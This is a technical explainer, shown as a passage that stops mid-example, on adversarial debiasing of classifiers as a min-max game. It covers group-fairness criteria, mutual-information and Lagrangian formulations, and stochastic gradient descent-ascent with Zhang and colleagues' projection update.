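# Adversarial debiasing of classifiers as a min-max game, and the convergence of stochastic gradient descent-ascent

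## Background: group fairness, min-max problems and stochastic gradients

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier so that its predictions carry little information about a protected attribute such as sex or race. Two models learn at once. The classifier predicts an outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the adversary predicts the applicant's sex from the classifier's output. Training penalises the classifier to the extent that the adversary succeeds. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) sets out the method for several definitions of fairness. The idea of two networks with opposed goals comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and another learns to spot them.

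This is a min-max problem, in which one set of weights is trained to minimize an objective and another to maximize it. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA), updates both sets with small, noisy gradient steps. SGDA does not always converge, and when it does, the resulting classifier is not necessarily fair.

### Classifiers and minibatches

A classifier takes the recorded features X of a person and returns a prediction Ŷ of a label Y. The prediction depends on a list of numbers, the weights w. In logistic regression, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that Y = 1. A neural network stacks many such operations and may have millions of weights.

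A loss function scores how far Ŷ lies from Y on one example, and L_P(w) is the average score over the data. Training lowers L_P. The gradient ∇L_P(w) holds one slope per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w − η_w · ∇L_P(w),

where the step size η_w sets how far each step goes.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates it by averaging the gradients of a minibatch of M randomly drawn examples. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) makes the two standard assumptions about such estimates. A single-sample gradient is unbiased, so it equals the true gradient on average, and its expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most a constant σ², the gradient variance. Averaging M independent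 samples reduces the variance to at most σ²/M. A batch of 100 therefore requires a hundred times as much computation as a single sample but reduces the typical error only tenfold. A convergence analysis must explicitly choose between many noisy steps and a few accurate ones for a fixed computational budget.

### Three definitions of group fairness

Write Z for the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. Demographic parity requires that Ŷ be independent of Z. For a yes-or-no decision this comes to

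P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1),

so a lender would approve the same share of women as of men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the true label into account. Equalized odds requires that Ŷ be independent of Z conditional on Y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equalized odds requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Equal opportunity requires this only for Y = 1, the desirable outcome, which here is repayment.

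Zhang and colleagues worked with the Adult dataset, a collection of census records whose standard task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They first trained a logistic regression with no fairness constraint. Treating a prediction of "above $50,000" as an approval, its results on 16,281 test records give these rates:

| Share approved among | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Criterion that requires equality |
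|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 8.2% | 25.4% | 17.2 | demographic parity |
| people who earn over $50,000 | 55.1% | 63.3% | 8.2 | equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| people who earn $50,000 or less | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.7 | equalized odds |

The classifier fails all three criteria, but even a classifier that made no mistakes would fail the first, demographic parity. In that test set 10.9% of the women and 30.0% of the men earn over $50,000, so perfect predictions would close the gaps in the lower two rows but leave a gap of 19.1 points in the top row. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because it lets a lender pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match.

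Equalized odds assumes the labels are correct, but labels can record past discrimination. For example, a group that the police arrest more often will look more criminal in arrest data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, point out that demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which makes it more useful where trustworthy labels are hard to get.

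A classifier generally cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of people with Y = 1 in the two groups. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate s. Group z then has the approval rate t·p_z + s·(1 − p_z), and the difference between the groups is (t − s)(p₁ − p₀). This difference is zero only if the groups have equal shares of positive labels, or if t = s, in which case the decisions contain no information about Y. Whoever trains the model therefore has to choose a criterion, and in adversarial debiasing that choice determines whether the adversary receives Ŷ alone or Ŷ together with Y.

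Real classifiers meet these criteria only approximately, so practitioners measure the gaps. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines the demographic parity gap as |P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)|, which is 17.2 points in the top row. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. If the score satisfies equalized odds, so does every decision that depends on the score alone, as Hardt and colleagues note. The converse fails, because two groups can have equal approval rates at one cut-off but quite different scores on either side of it.

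### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea of making a classifier fair by removing Z from its inputs, because the other features predict Z (redundant encodings). *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending models, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Lenders still have a legal reason to remove Z, because anti-discrimination law treats the use of a protected attribute in a decision as a harm in its own right (disparate treatment).

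In the Adult data, the other columns strongly predict a person's sex. One column records the person's relationship within the household, with values that include "Husband" and "Wife". Ceccon and colleagues trained a model to predict sex from the other columns, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so random guessing scores 0.5.

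They also trained ordinary logistic regressions on only the non-protected features. On Adult, the true positive rate was still 8 points higher for men than for women, about the same gap as in the table above, where the inputs included sex. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only rough. The gap was 36 points with marital status as the protected attribute, and 17 points between white and Black defendants on Compas, a dataset about reoffending.

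An artificial example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the mechanism. Each person belongs to group Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and has a hidden quality v drawn from a normal distribution with mean Z and variance 1. The classifier receives a noisy measurement m of v, and the label is 1 if a second, independent noisy measurement of v is positive. Both noises have variance 1. Suppose the classifier approves everyone with m above zero, without using Z. It then approves 76% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. Among people with a positive label, it approves 83% of group 1 and 67% of group 0, and among people with a negative label, 53% and 33%, so all three criteria fail.

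When Zhang and colleagues kept Z in the inputs and trained for demographic parity, the classifier learned a negative weight on Z. This cancelled the group difference in m, because m − Z has the same distribution in both groups. The correction would have been impossible without Z as an input. However, disparate-treatment rules restrict this kind of explicit use of Z, so a lender may not be free to adopt it.

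### Who moves first

In a min-max problem, one player chooses w to minimize a function f(w,u) and another chooses u to maximize it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, distinguish games in which both players choose simultaneously from sequential games, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before replying. They argue that most machine learning applications are sequential. Debiasing is also sequential, because once a classifier is in use, anyone with access to its outputs can train a model to recover Z from them.

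If the second player always replies as well as possible, the first player's choice of w has the value

Φ(w) = max over u of f(w,u),

the primal function, and the first player's problem is simply to minimise Φ. In adversarial debiasing f(w,u) = L_P(w) − α·L_A(w,u), where L_A is the adversary's loss, low when it predicts Z well, and the fairness weight α sets how much that loss counts. Φ(w) is then the classifier's own loss plus a penalty that grows with the success of the best possible adversary.

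The order of the min and the max matters, as a small example shows. Let f(w,u) = (w − u)², with w and u between 0 and 1. The first player chooses w to be close to u, and the second chooses u to be far from w.

If the player choosing w moves first, the other player picks the end of the interval farther from w, so Φ(w) is the larger of w² and (1 − w)². This is smallest at w = 1/2, so the min-max value is 1/4. If the player choosing u moves first, the other player sets w = u, so the max-min value is 0.

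Moving second is never a disadvantage, because max-min is never greater than min-max. For any w and u, the minimum of f over its first argument is at most f(w,u), which is at most the maximum over its second. By Sion's minimax theorem, the two are equal when f is convex in w and concave in u and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The example violates this condition because (w − u)² is convex rather than concave in u. Neural networks generally violate it too, as Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) stress in their survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, which lists fair machine learning among the applications.

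The same example has no Nash equilibrium in single choices, meaning no pair (w,u) from which neither player would want to move alone, because the first player always wants to close the distance between w and u and the second to open it. Φ also has a corner at its minimum, w = 1/2. As w passes this point, the best reply jumps from u = 1 to u = 0 and the slope of Φ jumps from −1 to +1, so Φ has no gradient there. Strong concavity in u, which much of the convergence theory assumes, removes such corners by guaranteeing a single best reply that shifts gradually with w.

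### Flat points, and how theory counts cost

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any point where it is flat is a global minimum. Φ is not convex when the classifier is a neural network. It can have many valleys of different depths, and a gradient gives only the slope at one point, so it can't show whether there is a deeper valley elsewhere. Exhaustive search is infeasible because a grid of ten values for each of only 100 weights already has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Lin and colleagues note that finding the global minimum of Φ is NP-hard in general, even when the adversary's side of the problem is easy, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

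Theorists therefore settle for finding an ε-stationary point, which is a w where the gradient of Φ has norm at most some small ε. Such a point may be a local minimum with a low or high value of Φ, or a saddle point, where Φ rises in some directions and falls in others.

Razaviyayn and colleagues point out that progress is harder to measure in a game than in ordinary training. Gradient descent on a single smooth function lowers it at every step if the step size is small enough, so the function's value tracks progress. In descent-ascent, the w-step pushes f down and the u-step pushes it back up, so a steady value of f may not mean convergence. Φ would be the right quantity to track, but computing Φ(w) even once requires training the adversary to its optimum for that w.

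Convergence results use order notation to describe how the amount of computation N(ε) grows as the target tolerance ε shrinks. The upper bound N(ε) = O(ε⁻⁴) means that N(ε) ≤ C·ε⁻⁴ for some constant C and all small enough ε. The lower bound N(ε) = Ω(ε⁻⁴) means that N(ε) ≥ c·ε⁻⁴ for some positive constant c and all small enough ε, and Θ(ε⁻⁴) means that both bounds hold. A tilde, as in Õ, means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies ε⁻² by 100 and ε⁻⁴ by 10,000. Because the notation hides constants, two algorithms of the same order can have very different running times.

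Gradient complexity, the usual measure of an algorithm's computation, is the number of single-sample gradients it computes before it reaches an ε-stationary point. It differs from the number of iterations because an iteration with batch size M uses M samples. In the main result of Lin and colleagues for SGDA, the number of iterations and the batch size both grow as ε⁻², so the gradient complexity is O(ε⁻⁴) when everything except ε stays fixed.

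## How a fairness constraint becomes a game between classifier and adversary

A developer can state the goal of debiasing as a constrained problem: among all classifiers whose output depends little on the protected attribute, find the one with the lowest prediction loss. In symbols,

minimise L_P(w) subject to D(w) ≤ c,

where D(w) measures how strongly Ŷ depends on Z, and c is the amount of dependence the developer will tolerate. Setting c = 0 demands full independence. A classifier that gives everyone the same score meets that demand, so the problem always has a solution, though possibly a useless one.

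### From a constraint to a penalty

The obvious choice for D is the demographic parity gap, but gradient descent cannot use it directly. A tiny change in w usually changes nobody's decision, so the gap stays constant over small regions of weight space and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan point out in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018). Mutual information covers the whole score instead of a single cut-off. It is the amount by which knowing Ŷ reduces uncertainty about Z:

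I(Ŷ;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ).

The entropy H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z) is the uncertainty about a person's group before seeing the score, and H(Z|Ŷ) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With natural logarithms, two groups of equal size have an entropy of log 2, about 0.693 nats. The mutual information H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Ŷ and Z are independent, which is demographic parity.

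The constraint itself is also awkward, because ordinary training has no means of keeping w inside a permitted region. The usual remedy is to drop the limit c and add the measure to the objective with a fixed weight:

minimise L_P(w) + α·I(Ŷ;Z).

### What the best adversary's loss measures

Computing I(Ŷ;Z) requires the share of each group among people with a given score. These shares are unknown for a neural network whose scores take a continuum of values, so the adversary estimates them. It receives Ŷ and returns a probability a that Z = 1. Its log loss is −log a if Z = 1 and −log(1 − a) if Z = 0.

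Take all the people with one particular score, and let q be the true share of them with Z = 1. The adversary's average loss on these people is

−q log a − (1 − q) log(1 − a) = [−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)] + KL(q‖a).

The bracket is the entropy of Z among these people. KL(q‖a) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a = q and positive otherwise. The best possible answer is therefore q, and the remaining loss is the entropy in the bracket. Averaging over all scores gives

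min over u of L_A(w,u) = H(Z|Ŷ),

provided the adversary is unrestricted, meaning that it can represent any function of the score. Because maximising −α·L_A is the same as minimising L_A, the inner problem of the game has the value

Φ(w) = max over u of [L_P(w) − α·L_A(w,u)] = L_P(w) − α·H(Z|Ŷ) = L_P(w) + α·I(Ŷ;Z) − α·H(Z).

The last term depends on the population and not on w, so it does not affect which w is best. The penalised problem has thus become the game

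min over w, max over u of L_P(w) − α·L_A(w,u).

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, proved the same identity for any number of groups. They note that with two groups the adversary's objective is exactly that of the original generative adversarial network.

The objective also arose outside the fairness literature. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, wanted classifiers for particle physics whose output does not depend on an uncertain property of the experiment, and that property plays the role of Z. They derived a lower bound on the game's value. If L_P is also a log loss, it cannot fall below H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known, and H(Z|Ŷ) cannot exceed H(Z). Hence

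Φ(w) ≥ H(Y|X) − α·H(Z),

with equality only if the classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of Z.

Often no classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of Z. When X includes Z, the most accurate classifier's average score in each group equals that group's share of positive labels. If these shares differ, as in the Adult data, that classifier can't satisfy demographic parity. The fairness weight α then sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

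### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans, and the lender approves 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, or 20% overall. Group 0 then makes up 75% of approved applicants (0.15/0.20) and 43.75% of refused applicants (0.35/0.80).

An adversary that knows only the decision does best by reporting these shares. Its average loss is 0.562 nats on approved applicants and 0.685 on refused ones, and the weighted average is

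0.2 × 0.562 + 0.8 × 0.685 ≈ 0.661.

Without the decision, the adversary's best loss would be 0.693, so the mutual information is about 0.032 nats. The table compares this case with three variations.

| Group sizes | Approval rates | Entropy of Z | Best log loss | Mutual information | Best accuracy (without Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 30% / 10% | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.032 | 60% (50%) |
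| 50% / 50% | 25% / 15% | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.008 | 55% (50%) |
| 50% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% (50%) |
| 90% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.011 | 90% (90%) |

For two equal groups with a small gap d between their approval rates and an overall approval rate p, the mutual information is approximately d²/(8p(1 − p)), so the penalty flattens as the gap closes. Suppose that allowing a small gap d lowers the prediction loss by b·d. With penalty weight α, the classifier then minimises −b·d + α·d²/(8p(1 − p)), and the minimum is at d = 4p(1 − p)·b/α. A larger α shrinks this gap, but no finite α removes it.

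The last row has the same 20-point gap as the first but only a third of the mutual information, because one group is small. Seeing the decision does not improve the adversary's best accuracy, since guessing "group 0" for everybody is right 90% of the time and no decision makes another guess better. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) analyses a family of adversary losses that runs from log loss to plain accuracy. The last row shows a weakness of the accuracy end, where an adversary can do no better than always guessing the larger group, even against a clearly unequal lender.

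### When the adversary's failure implies fairness

Zhang and colleagues link the adversary's loss to fairness in two propositions. Proposition 2 concerns demographic parity. If Z is discrete, the adversary receives only Ŷ, and its log loss is the lowest any function of Ŷ can achieve and equals H(Z), then Ŷ is independent of Z.

The proof is by contradiction. If Ŷ and Z were dependent, H(Z|Ŷ) would be smaller than H(Z). An adversary that reported the true group shares for each score would then achieve a loss of H(Z|Ŷ), which contradicts the assumption that the lowest loss is H(Z). The lender above does not satisfy demographic parity, because its decisions allow an adversary to reach a loss of 0.661, which is below 0.693.

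Proposition 3 does the same for equalized odds. The adversary receives Y along with Ŷ, and the benchmark changes from H(Z) to H(Z|Y), because the true label alone gives some information about the group. If the best adversary cannot get its loss below H(Z|Y), then Ŷ is independent of Z among people with the same label. In the corresponding game, the classifier minimises L_P(w) + α·I(Ŷ;Z|Y), up to a constant. For equal opportunity, Zhang and colleagues train the adversary only on examples with the relevant label.

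In the Adult test set, the benchmark changes from 0.636 nats, the entropy of sex, to 0.611, the lowest loss when predicting sex only from whether each person earns over $50,000. Adding the decisions of the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained without a fairness constraint lowers the best loss to about 0.604. The classifier therefore accounts for about 0.008 nats, and an adversary trained for equalized odds penalises only that part.

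Both propositions require exact equality, which training never reaches, but near equality still limits the demographic parity gap. If the best adversary's loss is δ below H(Z) and the two groups are equal in size, Pinsker's inequality implies a gap of at most √(2δ) at every cut-off. When δ is 0.001 nats, the gap is at most 4.5 percentage points. For the 30%/10% lender, the bound is 25 points and the true gap is 20.

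The harder assumption is that the adversary is the best possible one. A weaker adversary has a higher loss, as the KL term above shows, so the game understates the dependence. Zhang and colleagues note that their argument still works for an adversary from a limited family, but with a weaker conclusion. For example, if a linear regression adversary fails to predict Z, this shows only that Ŷ has no linear relationship with Z.

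A classifier can defeat a linear adversary and still treat two groups very differently. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.5, while half of group 1 scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average scores are equal, so a linear adversary detects no difference. But a cut-off of 0.7 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, and an unrestricted adversary could identify every person's group from their score.

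The propositions also assume that training has reached this state. Zhang and colleagues address whether it does separately in Proposition 1, under convexity assumptions that neural networks do not meet.

### An adversary on the output or on a representation

Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the classifier's score rather than its yes-or-no decision, because gradients must pass from the adversary back into the classifier. An older paper, *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015), places the adversary further inside the network. It trains an encoder to turn a person's features X into a representation R, a shorter list of numbers. One network predicts Y from R, another reconstructs X from R, and the adversary predicts Z from R.

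The encoder minimises a weighted sum of the prediction loss, the reconstruction error and the adversary's success. Without the first two terms, a constant R would be optimal, since it reveals nothing about the protected attribute Z. This design is meant to let one organisation remove Z from the data so that others can build their own classifiers on R without considering fairness.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, supply a guarantee for such reuse. Their method, LAFTR, replaces the log loss with a score that gives both groups equal weight:

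P(guess 0 | Z = 0) + P(guess 1 | Z = 1) − 1.

If a yes-or-no classifier built on R favours group 0, an adversary could copy it and guess "group 0" for every approval and "group 1" for every refusal. The adversary's score would equal the classifier's demographic parity gap, which is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2 for the lender above. The best adversary on R scores at least as high, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of any classifier built on R. A similar argument covers equalized odds if the adversary also receives Y.

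The LAFTR score is 0.2 in both the first and last rows of the table, but mutual information differs by a factor of three. Madras and colleagues make this objection to log loss, which Edwards and Storkey used, and give an artificial example with unequal groups where log loss is a misleading objective for the adversary. Their score also gives a penalty proportional to the gap, so in the calculation above any finite weight α greater than b would close the gap entirely. They concede that such a score can be hard to optimise with gradients.

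Kairouz and colleagues reach a related guarantee through the data-processing inequality, under which no computation on R can increase the information it holds about Z. If R is independent of Z, every prediction from R therefore satisfies demographic parity. No equally general result exists for equalized odds, because that criterion depends on a particular label, and the encoder's designers may not know which label later users will predict.

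An adversary applied to the classifier's output constrains only that output. Madras and colleagues observe that the adversary's best score equals the classifier's gap, so with their loss the game amounts to adding the gap to the objective. The hidden layers may still contain Z, and a classifier may even need Z to correct for group differences, as in the artificial example of Zhang and colleagues.

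Madras and colleagues compared the two designs on health insurance records of over 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained encoders to predict a measure of a patient's risk of death, then trained ordinary classifiers on the frozen representations to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. They measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates.

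LAFTR was the fairest method on seven of the ten tasks. On one of them, its unfairness was 0.199, compared with 0.450 for an output adversary. On average, the output adversary did about as well as an ordinary network with a fairness penalty. But LAFTR's representations still contained some information about age. A new network trained to predict age from them was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the output-adversary design and about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

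The case for putting the adversary on a hidden layer is weaker when only one decision matters. Louppe and colleagues point out that their theory needs an adversary only on the one-dimensional output. Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, tried both versions on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, using the objective L_P − α·L_A with α = 1. The adversary on a hidden layer made training less stable and was no stronger than the one on the output. With the output adversary, the difference between the shares of Black and white defendants rated high-risk fell from 21 percentage points to 2, while the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.70. Removing every trace of Z from a hidden layer is a stricter requirement than making the output fair, and it makes sense mainly when other people will use that layer.

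### A second player who sets multipliers

Constrained optimisation has a much older way of producing a game. The Lagrangian method assigns each constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which is a price per unit of violation. The first player chooses the classifier to minimise the loss plus the total price, and the second player chooses the multipliers to maximise it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, apply this to fairness. They write demographic parity as a list of explicit constraints, two for each group:

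P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) − P(Ŷ = 1) ≤ c and P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) ≤ c.

For two groups, the second player sets four multipliers and makes no predictions, whereas an adversary network may have thousands of weights. In the 30%/10% example, each group's rate is 10 points from the overall rate of 20%, so with c = 0.01 the violation is 9 points. The second player then raises the multipliers on the violated constraints.

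The multipliers change the loss for individual decisions. Suppose λ applies to the constraint that limits approvals in group 0. Approving a member of group 0 then adds λ to the loss, and approving a member of group 1 subtracts λ. If every mistake otherwise has a loss of 1, a classifier with access to Z approves members of group 0 whose probability of repaying exceeds (1 + λ)/2, and members of group 1 above (1 − λ)/2. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 55% and 45%. Any algorithm that can train a classifier with a different loss for each example can therefore act as the first player. The algorithm needs Z during training, but the finished classifier need not take Z as an input.

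Agarwal and colleagues let the first player choose a probability distribution over classifiers and draw one at random for each decision. The error and approval rates are then linear in that distribution, and the payoff is also linear in the multipliers. If the multipliers sum to at most B, min-max equals max-min, even when the classifiers are neural networks. The second player repeatedly raises the multipliers on violated constraints, and the first player trains a new classifier in response each time. The average of these classifiers approaches the solution.

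If the result is within ν of the saddle point, its error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2ν, and it exceeds each constraint's limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, apart from sampling error in both cases. For demographic parity with two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.1, the theorem allows an excess violation of 12 percentage points even after as many as 260,000 rounds, each of which trains a classifier. The bound appears to be very pessimistic, because in experiments on four datasets the method matched or beat three earlier techniques for almost every trade-off.

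The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes every training problem is solved exactly, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. The solution is also a lottery over models, so two identical applicants may receive different decisions. Cotter and colleagues show that the lottery is sometimes unavoidable by giving an example in which no single model and set of multipliers form an equilibrium. They also prove that a lottery over at most m + 1 models is enough when there are m constraints.

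Cotter and colleagues let the second player use true approval rates while the classifier trains on a smooth substitute, because the second player only needs to evaluate the constraints and never differentiates them with respect to w. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extend this line of work from yes-or-no decisions to labels with more than two values.

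### Penalty against constraint

The two games are closer than they look. Take an adversary that receives only the yes-or-no decision and trains on the LAFTR score. Let a₀ and a₁ be its probabilities of guessing "group 1" after a refusal and after an approval, and let r₀ and r₁ be the groups' approval rates. Its score simplifies to

(a₀ − a₁)·(r₀ − r₁).

The product α(a₀ − a₁) can take any value between −α and α. This adversary is a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint r₀ = r₁, with size at most α.

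Unlike the adversarial game, the Lagrangian game includes a limit, c, on how much dependence is acceptable. In Agarwal and colleagues' game, the second player's best reply is to set the multiplier on the most violated constraint to the bound B and the others to zero, or to set every multiplier to zero if no constraint is violated. The classifier's penalty is therefore B times the largest excess over c, and zero once it is within the limit. The adversarial game penalizes any dependence.

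Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight α is the wrong tool for a requirement that must be met. The value of α doesn't show how large the gap will be, so a developer has to train, measure the gap, adjust α and train again. In an experiment they reproduce, which limits a network's size instead of its unfairness, this search took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because a developer can relax the fairness requirement by lowering α and describe the change as routine tuning.

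Their other objection is that a fixed penalty weight can miss the best permitted classifier. Let the prediction loss be cos x and the dependence sin x, for x between 0° and 90°, and require sin x ≤ 0.5. The best permitted point is x = 30°, where the loss is 0.87. With a penalty of weight α, the objective becomes cos x + α·sin x, which is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. The minimum is at 90° for α below 1, where the loss is 0 and the dependence is 1, and at 0° for α above 1, where the loss is 1 and the dependence is 0. No value of α produces 30°, because a fixed weight can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. Randomised classifiers avoid this problem for error and approval rates, because mixing two classifiers mixes both rates in the same proportion, which makes the trade-off curve convex.

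An adversarial game can also have an explicit limit. Requiring I(Ŷ;Z) ≤ c is the same as requiring the best adversary's loss to be at least H(Z) − c, so training can adjust α as it goes:

α ← max(0, α + η·(H(Z) − c − L_A)),

where η is a step size. With c = 0.01 the 30%/10% lender would need an adversary loss of at least 0.683. The actual value is 0.661, so α rises. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) takes this approach for representations, and shows that a range of earlier methods approximately solve the same constrained problem with the multipliers frozen.

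A limit in nats is hard to interpret. At an overall approval rate of 20%, a limit of 0.01 nats still allows the approval rates of two groups of equal size to differ by about 11 percentage points. A weak adversary would also make the constraint appear satisfied when it is not.

A fixed penalty is easier to train and analyse. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier updates before the Lagrangian method found the right answer, even on their one-dimensional example. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) favour constraints because they are easier to specify than weights. However, they found no algorithm with convergence guarantees for neural networks when both the loss and the constraints are noisy, non-convex and non-smooth. With α fixed, the second player controls only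 u, and SGDA has convergence guarantees if f is smooth and the adversary's problem is well behaved.

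## How the game is trained in practice

SGDA trains the classifier and the adversary together, one minibatch at a time. For each batch of M people, the program takes three steps:

1. Forward pass: The classifier computes a score ŷ for each person. The adversary receives the scores, plus the true labels if the goal is equalized odds, and returns its probability a that Z = 1. The program averages both losses over the batch.
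2. Adversary update: The program computes the gradient of L_A with respect to u and takes a step that lowers the adversary's loss, u ← u − η_u·∇_u L_A.
3. Classifier update: The program computes two gradients with respect to w, g = ∇L_P and h = ∇_w L_A, and sets w ← w − η_w·(g − αh).

Since f = L_P − α·L_A, step 3 is a descent step on f. Step 2 is an ascent step on f, apart from a factor of α that can be accounted for by rescaling η_u.

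The gradient h passes through the adversary to reach the classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is ŷ = σ(r), where r is the weighted sum of the features (the logit) and σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) converts r to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the adversary outputs a = σ(u·r + b). For one person, the derivative of L_P with respect to r is then ŷ − y, and the derivative of L_A is (a − z)·u.

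Suppose y = 1, ŷ = 0.6, a = 0.6, u = 0.5 and α = 1. The slope of L_P is −0.4, so ordinary training would raise this person's score. For someone in group 1, the slope of L_A is −0.2, and the combined slope is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. For someone in group 0, the slope of L_A is +0.3, and the combined slope is −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. A higher score raises this adversary's estimated probability of group 1, so training raises scores faster in group 0.

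### The projection

A step that lowers L_P can also make Z easier to predict. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replaced g − αh with

d = g − proj(g onto h) − αh,

where proj(g onto h) = (g·h/|h|²)·h is the part of g that points along h, or zero if h is zero. An example with two weights shows the effect. Let h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. A small step −η·d changes L_P by about −η·(g·d) and L_A by about −η·(h·d). The table gives these changes per unit of η for two values of g.

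| g | Update | d | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | plain | (1.5, 2) | −7 | −1.5 |
| (2, 2) | with projection | (−0.5, 2) | −3 | +0.5 |
| (−2, 2) | plain | (−2.5, 2) | −9 | +2.5 |
| (−2, 2) | with projection | (−0.5, 2) | −5 | +0.5 |

With g = (2, 2) the two goals conflict, and the plain step helps the adversary. The projection removes (2, 0) from g, and L_A rises. With g = (−2, 2) there is no conflict, because the step that improves the predictions also hurts the adversary. The projection still removes (−2, 0), and both losses change less favourably than under the plain step.

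The term αh is still necessary. Without it, no part of the classifier's update would be designed to increase the adversary's loss, and Zhang and colleagues expect that noise in the gradients would then make the update reduce it.

Collecting the terms in h gives another way to read the rule:

d = g − (α + g·h/|h|²)·h.

The projected step is the plain update with a fairness weight that changes at every step. In the table, the weight is 2.5 for g = (2, 2) and −1.5 for g = (−2, 2), although α is 0.5 in both cases. So the projected step is generally not the gradient of f for any fixed α.

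The vector left after subtracting from g its projection onto h need not be the gradient of any function. For example, let L_P = w₁ and, for the current adversary, L_A = w₁ + w₂²/2. Then g = (1, 0), h = (1, w₂), and g minus its projection is (w₂², −w₂)/(1 + w₂²). If this were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to w₂ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to w₁. These derivatives are 2w₂/(1 + w₂²)² and 0, which differ whenever w₂ ≠ 0.

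Minibatches can also bias the step. SGDA theory assumes that the estimated step is right on average, but the projection is not linear in h, so unbiased estimates of g and h don't give an unbiased d. Let g = (2, 2) as before, and suppose that half of the batches give h = (1, 1) and half give h = (1, −1). The average h is still (1, 0). The two projections are (2, 2) and (0, 0), and the average d is (0.5, 1). The average step therefore lowers L_A by 0.5 per unit of η, whereas the same rule with the exact gradient would have raised it by 0.5.

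Some later work leaves the projection out. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial debiasing as plain descent-ascent and applies it to boosted decision trees. Convergence theorems for SGDA cover this plain version.

### Where the projected update settles

The two parts of d, g − proj(g onto h) and −αh, are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel. The step is therefore zero only where both ∇L_P and ∇_w L_A are zero. The plain update stops wherever g = αh, a compromise between accuracy and fairness.

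For a logistic regression, ∇L_P vanishes only at the most accurate classifier, which is usually unfair. Training with the projection can still approach a fair classifier, as a small game shows. Let

L_P = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)² and L_A = ½u² − u·w₁.

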